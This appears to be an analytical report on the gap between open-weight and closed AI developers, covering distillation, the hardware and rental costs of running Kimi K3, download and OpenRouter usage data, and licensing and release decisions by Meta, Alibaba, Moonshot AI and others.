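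Published methods are unlikely to favour developers with less compute, because anyone can read them and closed developers have more chips on which to apply them. Open-weight developers publish much more than closed ones do, so publication probably helps closed developers on balance. Open-weight developers gain from information that leaks out of closed ones through job moves, gossip and the visible behaviour of products. Even this advantage is probably modest, because people change jobs in both directions.

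Sharing helps open-weight developers get more from their experiment budgets. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed attention to DeepSeek-V2 and its method of distributing work among experts to DeepSeek-V3, though Moonshot AI modified the method for experts. KDA is related to Gated DeltaNet, a late-2024 design that draws heavily on academic research. Recent Qwen models use a similar architecture. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that this deliberate sharing lets Chinese developers settle on new standards much faster than American developers, who trade secrets informally with friends.

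Copying other developers' methods has not removed the need for experiments. Final training runs took only a slightly larger share of R&D compute spending at Z.ai than at OpenAI. If Z.ai could simply copy finished training methods, its share should be far larger.

Copying a new method also takes time, perhaps three months, because a developer must work out how it operates and then train a model with it. This delay depends little on the size of the compute gap, as long as the developer can afford the training run. Copying could therefore help explain why the lag has changed by only a few months even as both sides have spent more.

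### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Strictly, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Customers who use a closed model through an API usually receive only its text, so they fine-tune their own model on its answers instead. People now call both methods distillation. With either method, the student learns from worked solutions and can skip much of the trial and error that produced them.

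Distillation helps developers who are behind more than it helps the leader. A company whose model is already the best has no stronger model to distil from, although it can still distil its own large models into smaller ones.

The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. That is about 4 billion tokens in total, compared with the trillions that developers use for pre-training. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI reports. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

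| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

With less than a fifth of R1's active parameters, the 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH but was 22 points behind on GPQA. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its score on GPQA, which has four options per question, was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute saved range from several-fold for GPQA to a factor of a hundred or more for MATH. A developer can get good scores on a few mathematics tests this way with very little compute,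 but broad knowledge is harder to transfer.

Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on a range of benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about one-sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so it reduced compute by at most a factor of six in this case.

OpenAI's "mini" models are weaker evidence, because their sizes are secret. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse at recalling facts.

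From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad set of skills, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Distillation doesn't have to account for the whole of a tenfold compute gap, because open-weight developers are still behind. With 15-fold annual growth, a four-month lag leaves only a factor of about four to explain, which a several-fold saving could cover. Open models also tend to trail further on private tests. This fits the explanation, since distillation transfers some narrow skills much better than general ability, but training towards well-known benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

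Distillation probably explains less of the catching up as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. Lambert wrote in February that constant distillation from the best closed models likely accounted for much of it, but that models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks. For this kind of training, a developer has to build its own practice environments and pay for the compute to run them.

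### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, and alleged that MiniMax alone had over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that a more cautious 10 million exchanges, at about 10,000 tokens each, would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its accusation.

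Closed developers can make distillation harder by suspending suspicious accounts, showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or restricting who may use a model. Ahmed estimates that this crackdown on distillation, among other pressures, could delay Chinese models.

K3 renewed the argument over how much these models owe to American ones. Lambert thinks distillation from closed American models made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. K3 came close to the best closed models on many different tests, which he attributes to steady work on data, architecture and training environments, the same problems that OpenAI and Anthropic have to solve. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to praise a competitor, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

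Moonshot AI's account of its training partly supports them. The company used its own earlier models to generate fine-tuning examples, and it distilled K3 from nine teacher models that were also its own. However, if those earlier models had learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, K3 could have inherited some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled". He thinks K3 clearly owes something to Claude, but nowhere near everything. The signs he collected include a user's finding that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another user noticed that K3's reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting. In a third test, K3, like Claude, gave lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved investing in Anthropic.

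None of these signs shows how much K3 learned from Claude. The web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model can pick up Claude's habits from it. Comparisons of the words that models overuse have the same weakness. One such analysis suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

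Mowshowitz also suspects that much of the distilled material came from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic released that model only five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot AI could therefore have used it in the last stages of training but not in the long first stage.

Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated how much different causes contributed to K3's unusually high benchmark scores. He attributed 15% to distillation from Claude, mostly from using closed models to judge K3's answers or training data rather than from imitating their text. He attributed 65% to various forms of training towards tests and popular uses, including cheating, and only 10% to innovations that Western developers did not already have. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can doubt K3's scores without believing that distillation explains most of them.

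Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the quality of K3's pre-training was about eight months behind that of the best closed models, based on how well K3 does mathematics without writing out intermediate steps. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, eight months corresponds to a sixfold gap, which is much closer to what one would expect from the difference in chips. Mowshowitz thinks K3's later training was closer to the frontier, at least in part because of distillation, which suggests that outside help would have mattered most at that stage.

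### What could widen the gap

Distillation and copying both depend on what closed developers reveal. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, competitors have no outputs to train on and may not even know what is possible. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. If effective compute at the frontier grew 15-fold a year, it would more than double during the 114-day delay that SemiAnalysis considered for Mythos. But withholding a model also means giving up sales, and closed developers need revenue to pay for their chips.

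The compute gap has probably widened already, and it could grow further as American companies build data centres that will each hold millions of chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and is less sure about later years.

Closed developers could also pull ahead by using their models to do AI research. If this raised their growth in effective compute from 15-fold to 20-fold a year while everyone else stayed at 15-fold, a tenfold gap would become 13-fold after one year and 18-fold after two. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the benefit to research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

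Open-weight developers can use AI in the same way. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips. In one of the company's tests, K3 cut the running time of such a program from 284 to 114 milliseconds. This kind of work lets developers do more with scarce chips. But running thousands of automated researchers also takes chips, and Leech left automated research out of his list of K3's advantages because he thought Moonshot AI had too few chips for it.

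## Usage and hosting data on who gains access

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people use these through hosting companies that charge by the token. Smaller models run on a single gaming graphics card, and in 2025 the best of them matched the strongest closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Public data on downloads and token use show which models are popular but little about who uses them.

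### Four kinds of access

Once the weights are public, people can use the model through a host, run it on their own hardware, modify it, or study its internal calculations. Using a host takes only an account and some money. The other three require chips, and how many depends mostly on the model's size.

| Kind of access | Who can afford it for a model with 8 billion parameters | Who can afford it for Kimi K3 |
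|---|---|---|
| Using it through a host | Almost anyone with an internet connection | Anyone who can pay about a dollar for a long task |
| Running it | Owners of a good gaming computer | Organisations that can spend about $50,000 a month |
| Modifying it | Students and small companies | Organisations with several servers |
| Studying its internals | Most university laboratories | A few well-funded laboratories |

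### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the parameters should fill

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that the format also stores a shared exponent for each block of parameters, which sets the scale of the block's numbers. One 8-bit exponent for every 32 parameters raises the total to 1.49 terabytes. The remaining 0.07 terabytes presumably come from parts of the model that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision.

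A model runs at full speed only if all its parameters fit in the chips' own memory. The hardware seller Exxact lists 1.4 terabytes of memory for Nvidia's server with eight B200 chips and 2.3 terabytes for the version with eight B300s. Kimi K3 is therefore slightly too big for the B200 server. Owners of larger 16-bit models often solve this problem by storing the parameters in fewer bits, but K3's parameters already use only four. The B300 server holds the model and leaves about 0.7 terabytes free, which is needed for the record of earlier tokens in each user's conversation.

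The deployment recipe for K3 from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, calls for at least eight GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors), and for several servers if many people will use the model. K3 can also run on a larger number of older chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on two servers with eight H200s each, after a memory fault in one program forced a switch to another.

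The prices below are based on the November 2026 medians in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 cloud providers.

| Chips | Memory | Does K3 fit? | On-demand rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1.4 TB | No | $64 | |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | Yes | $75 | $54,000 |
| 16 H200s | 2.3 TB | Yes | $74 | $54,000 |
| 16 B200s | 2.9 TB | Yes | $128 | $93,000 |

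Customers who commit to a longer term pay less. The median price for a B300 is $5.02 an hour reserved, compared with $9.32 on demand. At the reserved price, renting eight costs about $29,000 a month.

Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates that an eight-chip B300 server would cost $400,000 to $500,000 or more. That price equals seven to nine months of on-demand rent and excludes electricity, cooling and staff. Cyfuture Cloud rents out chips, so it has some reason to make buying look expensive, but the consultancy IntuitionLabs cites the same range for a server with eight older B200s.

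Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips. The obvious source is Nvidia's GB300 rack, which has 72 chips and 20 terabytes of chip memory, according to Nvidia. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates the price at about $5 million, based on purchase orders from August 2026, and the power demand at about 140 kilowatts. Other price estimates range from $3 million to $6.5 million.

### Busy servers and idle ones

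To generate a token, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory, but it can use the same read to generate tokens for many users at once. Shared servers therefore cost far less per token than private ones.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip (21.9 million an hour) on a coding workload in which each user received 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens, assuming a chip costs $2.26 an hour. At Sarı's median on-demand price, the cost would be $0.43 per million tokens.

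If one person rents eight B300s for $75 an hour and, as the only user, runs them continuously at 100 tokens per second, they produce 360,000 tokens an hour at a cost of about $207 per million. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis's figure looks lower because it counts input tokens as well as output, but a busy server is still far cheaper per token than a private one.

An organisation would need to use a model heavily to justify hosting its own copy on cost alone. Renting eight B300 GPUs on demand for a month costs as much as 3.6 billion output tokens at Moonshot AI's price, excluding input charges. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company might still accept the expense.

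### Models that fit on a graphics card

A person can run a much smaller model for a few thousand dollars. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits within the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on such a card, then priced under $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

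Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, show how the spread can happen in two steps. The scores for o1 and EXAONE come from Epoch AI's comparison, and DeepSeek published R1's.

| Model | Release | Parameters | GPQA-Diamond | How people could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Undisclosed | 75% | Only through OpenAI or a licensed host |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 71.5% | On a server with many chips |
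| EXAONE 4.0 32B, from LG | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | On one graphics card |

When a large open-weight model comes close to the best closed ones, companies and governments with servers gain a copy that they control. Smaller developers then fit similar ability into fewer parameters, so individuals gain a copy they control too. The large open model can speed up this work because anyone with a copy can generate unlimited training examples, and no developer can cut off their access. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models, and the version with 32 billion parameters matched the GPQA-Diamond score that OpenAI's o1-mini had reached four months earlier.

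Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI had listed no newer study of consumer hardware by late November 2026. Its later work covers large open models. The lag for graphics cards could have grown since the estimate, because the leading open models have become several times larger while a card's memory has not. However, Meta has run Muse Spark Open on two high-end Apple desktops, which cost much more than a graphics card but fit in an office and need no special cooling.

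### Modifying and studying a model

Modifying a model can take far more memory than running it. For each parameter, the usual training algorithm stores the parameter itself, its next adjustment and running averages of its past adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes. Retraining every parameter of Kimi K3 this way would take about 45 terabytes of memory, which would require three GB300 racks at roughly $5 million each. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 128 gigabytes, which two rented H100s can supply for about $8 an hour.

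Most people use a cheaper method, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The computer must still hold the original model, so training an adapter for K3 would require at least the hardware needed to run K3. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up only 4 gigabytes. Sarı reports a median rent of $0.72 an hour for an RTX 5090, so ten hours of training would cost about $7, which is cheap enough for almost any purpose, including removing the model's safeguards.

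Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed more than 500 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open models and found that 258 of them required access to the weights. They sorted the work into eight types. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and training it further on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly required the weights, because closed developers offer only limited versions of either. Prompting, or sending inputs and recording the outputs, did not require the weights, and it was almost all that researchers did in 137 papers that used closed models.

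Academics contributed to nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights and company researchers to about half, with some overlap. US organisations contributed to 64% of these papers and Chinese organisations to 38%. These shares are weak evidence about use outside research, because universities publish more of their work than companies do.

Most of the models that these researchers used had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one or a few chips. A laboratory with an ordinary budget can therefore study how language models work in general, but it may have to assume that its findings also hold for models forty times larger. Governments can study larger models directly. The US government's testers, for example, rented chips to run DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves.

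### The price of a task through a host

Hosts charge by the token, so a task can be expensive even at a low price per token if the model writes a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index, which reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens used. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* provides the later figures in the table for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, K3 and GLM-5.2, each at its maximum reasoning setting.

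| Model | Weights | Cost per task, 17 July 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open since 27 July | $0.94 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | $0.04 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July update | Open | | $0.028 |

Open weights do not guarantee a low price. K3 cost nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 20 times as much as V4-Pro. Moonshot AI raised its output price from $4 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for K3. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 to complete the index, but its output cost about $2,000, compared with about $660 for K2.6.

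Much of the rest of the difference reflects quality. On the July index, K3 scored 57 points, GLM-5.2 51 and V4-Pro 44. A customer with $20 could run about 21 tasks on K3 or 500 on V4-Pro, which makes V4-Pro the better value for simple work.

Prices fell quickly for cheaper models. Willison pointed to an updated V4-Flash that scored 50 on the index at about $0.028 a task, less than V4-Pro had cost. However, scores from different months are not always comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index. Its *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists K3 at 44 points, although the model has not changed.

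### Outside hosts and Moonshot AI's shortage of chips

The launch of Kimi K3 showed how little demand a start-up can serve alone. Within 48 hours, requests had nearly used up Moonshot AI's computing capacity, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). The company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its capacity for existing subscribers. It planned to reopen sales gradually and sell programming use under a separate membership, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

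A closed developer in this position can only find more chips, raise prices or turn customers away. Moonshot AI published the weights a week later, and outside hosts began selling access the same day. Artificial Analysis later counted 19 providers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He added that limited compute makes this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers but does not fully explain why they chose it.

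Many of these hosts use American chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) found at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China that offered DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon's Bedrock service. They also name Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, three American companies that serve Chinese models on American chips. They see a contradiction in US policy, because the government restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy or rent while American data centres abroad help those developers' models win users.

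The November rule on remote access probably barely changes this, because a host running DeepSeek's model for a customer in Brazil supplies computing power to that customer, not to a Chinese company.

Outside hosts relieve only part of a developer's compute shortage. They provide inference, so Moonshot AI still needs its own chips to train its next model. They also compete with Moonshot AI for customers, and how much it earns from them depends on the licence. But each customer they serve leaves Moonshot AI with more computing capacity for its remaining subscribers or for research.

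The same open-weight model may perform slightly differently from one host to another, because hosts choose their own software and number formats. A buyer who chooses a host only on price may therefore get worse answers than the model's benchmark scores suggest. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began publishing an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

### Downloads by country

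*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed count of downloads. It tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face and groups them by where the developer is headquartered.

| Developer's location | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
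| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about four-fifths. Models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai have had far fewer.

The table groups downloads by the country where the model was developed, not where the downloader is located, so a German company that downloads Qwen adds to the Chinese total.

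Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, including those from automated programs. A software company may test its product every night with a small model and download it again each time, which adds hundreds of downloads a year for one user. A host, by contrast, can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Many companies keep their own copies, and others download from sites the count leaves out, such as ModelScope.

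Download counts for large models can far exceed the number of installations. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, had been downloaded 11.7 million times by May 2026. If each download had gone to a separate eight-chip server, those servers would contain 94 million chips. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to only about 20 million H100s worldwide.

About three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. That fits with the hardware costs, but small models are also the ones that automated tests download most often. To allow for this, Lambert and Brand divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below that model's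 count. On this measure, some American models look much more popular than the national totals suggest.

China's share of downloads is smaller in a broader count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 17.1% in the most recent year studied, ahead of the United States for the first time. That study included all kinds of open model, such as image generators and classifiers, while Lambert and Brand chose leading language models and left out much of the rest. Both studies show China passing the United States, but its share depends heavily on which models are counted.

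Derivative models are better evidence of modification, because someone had to make and publish each one. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand recorded in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Their count excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format, though it still includes some spam. It also omits fine-tuned models that companies keep private.

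### Token shares on OpenRouter

Token counts measure use more directly than downloads do. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes through its marketplace. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The investor Tunguz calculated that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model.

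Token use and downloads can differ greatly for the same model. Meta's Llama family has the second-highest number of downloads, but by August 2025 its token share had dropped to zero in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had few downloads but reached 27.2% of the tokens in that data within about a month of its release. Lambert and Brand find that downloads and usage broadly agree, which is true of the rise of Chinese models but not of individual developers.

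OpenRouter's figures do not measure global use, although reports often present them that way. The platform handles only 1% to 2% of the world's tokens, according to a rough figure in TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), and its customers tend to favour open models. Its data excludes use of ChatGPT and direct purchases from Anthropic. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented this as a share of global use.

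OpenRouter's customers also do an unusual amount of programming, which made up over half of the tokens by the end of 2025, according to Dataconomy. Dataconomy also reports that free promotions raised the token count for MiniMax's M2.5. Developers who try a free model for a week may not keep using it once they have to pay.

Token shares also overstate open-weight models' share of spending. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times more. If that applied to all closed models, the 69.1% of tokens from open-weight models would account for about 7% to 18% of spending.

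Companies' own use is harder to observe. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the company was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert writes in Interconnects that OpenAI and Anthropic have a massive lead over open-weight models in business adoption for coding. Both can be true if companies use cheap models for routine tasks and expensive ones for difficult work. A representative survey of how companies divide their tasks and spending between models would be better evidence than token counts or individual cases.

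### How evenly access spreads

Once the largest models are released, access is limited mostly by hardware rather than by the weights. A university with $50,000 could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 for less than a month, and even buyers with more money may have to wait for chips. In November 2026, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings. These listings are catalogue entries, many with unknown stock, so they do not measure how many chips are idle. Rising prices also suggest that chips are scarce. The median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45, partly because more expensive chips were added to the group.

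Use of open-weight models is spread much more evenly than control over them. Hosts spread the cost of a server over thousands of customers, so someone who could never afford the chips can still pay a few cents to have a model do a task. But these customers depend on a company that can read their requests, change its prices or refuse to serve them. Closed models have the same drawback, but 19 providers offer K3, so a customer turned away by one can go to another.

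The hardware limit also weakens with time. If the pattern of 2025 continues, in about a year anyone with a good graphics card will be able to run, modify and study a model with roughly today's best benchmark scores. By then the best models will have improved, and the largest open ones will probably still need a server.

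## Case histories of release decisions and how compute is paid for

Rising training costs have not led developers steadily towards closed models. In 2026 Meta launched a closed flagship and later published the weights of a version of it, while Alibaba opened its largest model for the first time but kept the next one closed. Moonshot AI kept publishing its flagships, under a licence that lets it charge large hosting companies. Release decisions depend in large part on who pays for the compute. A company with income from advertising, cloud services or chips can afford to give a model away, but a start-up has to find customers or investors.

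### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the business case for open release in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that Meta loses little by giving its models away because selling access to them is not its business model. He also wanted outside developers to improve the tools around Llama, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed model the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules.

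A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded about open-sourcing models and cited risks from superintelligence, according to Nolan (2025) in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, only as a service. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) noted that Llama had received a middling reaction and that Zuckerberg promised open models later in the Muse family.

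Meta sold the new models cheaply. Zuckerberg said other laboratories' pricing "has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, which points out that Meta can cover its costs with advertising revenue. Muse Spark 1.2, also closed, followed on 5 August with two price levels, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers pay $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Everyone else pays $1.25 and $4.25. The discount of about $4 per million output tokens suggests that Meta values this data highly, and it gets no such data from people who run a downloaded copy of a model.

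Five days after that launch, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It also released Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needs open models that can compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta was also motivated by its recent models falling short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and by the need to reassure investors. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* emphasised customers' rising inference costs and desire for more control.

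Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, ten weeks after the closed launch. It first gave the model extra safety training, and it chose its own licence, with some commercial limits, instead of Apache 2.0. Meta is still keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, so its policy is now closer to Google's policy of publishing some models and selling access to the best than to the one Zuckerberg defended in 2024.

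### Alibaba

Alibaba published many Qwen models but offered the largest, Max, only through its cloud service. Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this split to 2024, when Alibaba, describing its first Qwen generation, distinguished a large open model from a large closed one. Qwen2.5-Max was still closed in 2025.

Alibaba changed its policy within days of Kimi K3's launch. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company had previewed the model and promised to release its weights. Alibaba published them in mid-August, its first release of weights for a Max model. Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so every 10 trillion training tokens would have taken 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Like Kimi K3, it may have used more training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, though that would have required about 67 trillion tokens.

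Alibaba kept some features exclusive to its cloud version. The downloadable version handles only text, always reasons before answering and accepts about 262,000 tokens of input by default. The cloud version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning, takes a million tokens by default and has built-in tools. MiniMax did much the same with its H3 video model, reserving for its own service several features that affect the quality of finished videos. A developer that splits a model this way gains users from the free version and can still charge for the features it holds back.

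In November Alibaba returned to its earlier practice of withholding its flagship model's weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new flagship also has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Alibaba would soon make smaller versions available.

Alibaba opened one of these models and closed the other, although both have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the choice. A simpler explanation than safety is that Alibaba wanted the cloud revenue. Qwen was already the most downloaded family of open-weight models, so another open flagship would have added less to its reputation than the first did. Safety is still a possible reason, because the launch followed incidents that had raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models, and Alibaba says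 it removed training data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot AI also cut hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it then published.

Alibaba's compute does not depend on sales of any one model. It has a large e-commerce business, and it is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Sizov's *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported that T-Head had filed to list in Hong Kong and that Alibaba aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

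### Moonshot AI's licence and DeepSeek's

Moonshot AI has no such parent business, but it has published more than it had to. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that the company released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report, fast attention code, a library for communication between experts, and tools for running agents. Three months later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service and promised the weights within 12 days. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the company had published them.

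Each time, Moonshot AI was the only seller for less than two weeks. It lost little from this with K3, because it did not have the chips to serve many more customers. The licence matters more in the long run, since it determines whether Moonshot AI earns anything when other companies serve the model.

| Model | Conditions for large products | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models (MIT licence) | None beyond keeping the licence notice | No one |
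| Kimi K3 | Very large commercial products must credit the model | Model-hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million over twelve months |
| Qwen3.8 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | Companies that sell model hosting or AI work assistants, with group revenue above $50 million over twelve months |

The terms for Kimi K3 mainly affect companies that would compete with Moonshot AI for customers. A hospital group with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, because it does not sell access to the model. A hosting start-up with $15 million in revenue doesn't need an agreement either, because it is below the revenue threshold. A large cloud company does need one, even if its hosting division is small, because the threshold counts the whole group's revenue. Alibaba's threshold is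 higher, but its licence also covers AI work assistants, a market in which Alibaba sells its own products.

DeepSeek doesn't charge the companies that serve its models. Amazon, for example, can offer a DeepSeek model through its Bedrock cloud service and keep all the revenue. DeepSeek can afford this more easily than Moonshot AI can because it belongs to a hedge fund, though that doesn't prove the fund's wealth is why it doesn't charge.

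The conditions on K3 did not stop other companies from hosting it. Moonshot AI's income from these hosts depends on the fees it negotiates and how many hosts are above the threshold. Even a small fee per token could help pay for training, and Moonshot AI would not have to use its own chips to earn it.

### Nvidia and Amazon

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. AI models and the chips they run on are complements, so a company that sells chips can gain from giving models away.

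Nvidia is putting $26 billion into research and development for open-weight models. Even spread over five years, that would be about as much per year as OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The newsletter A Letter a Day explains the investment by reasoning that open models leave more of a customer's spending for servers. If a customer spends $100 on AI and a closed developer keeps $50 as gross profit, the other $50 pays for servers. If the customer instead uses a free model through a host that keeps $10, $90 pays for servers.

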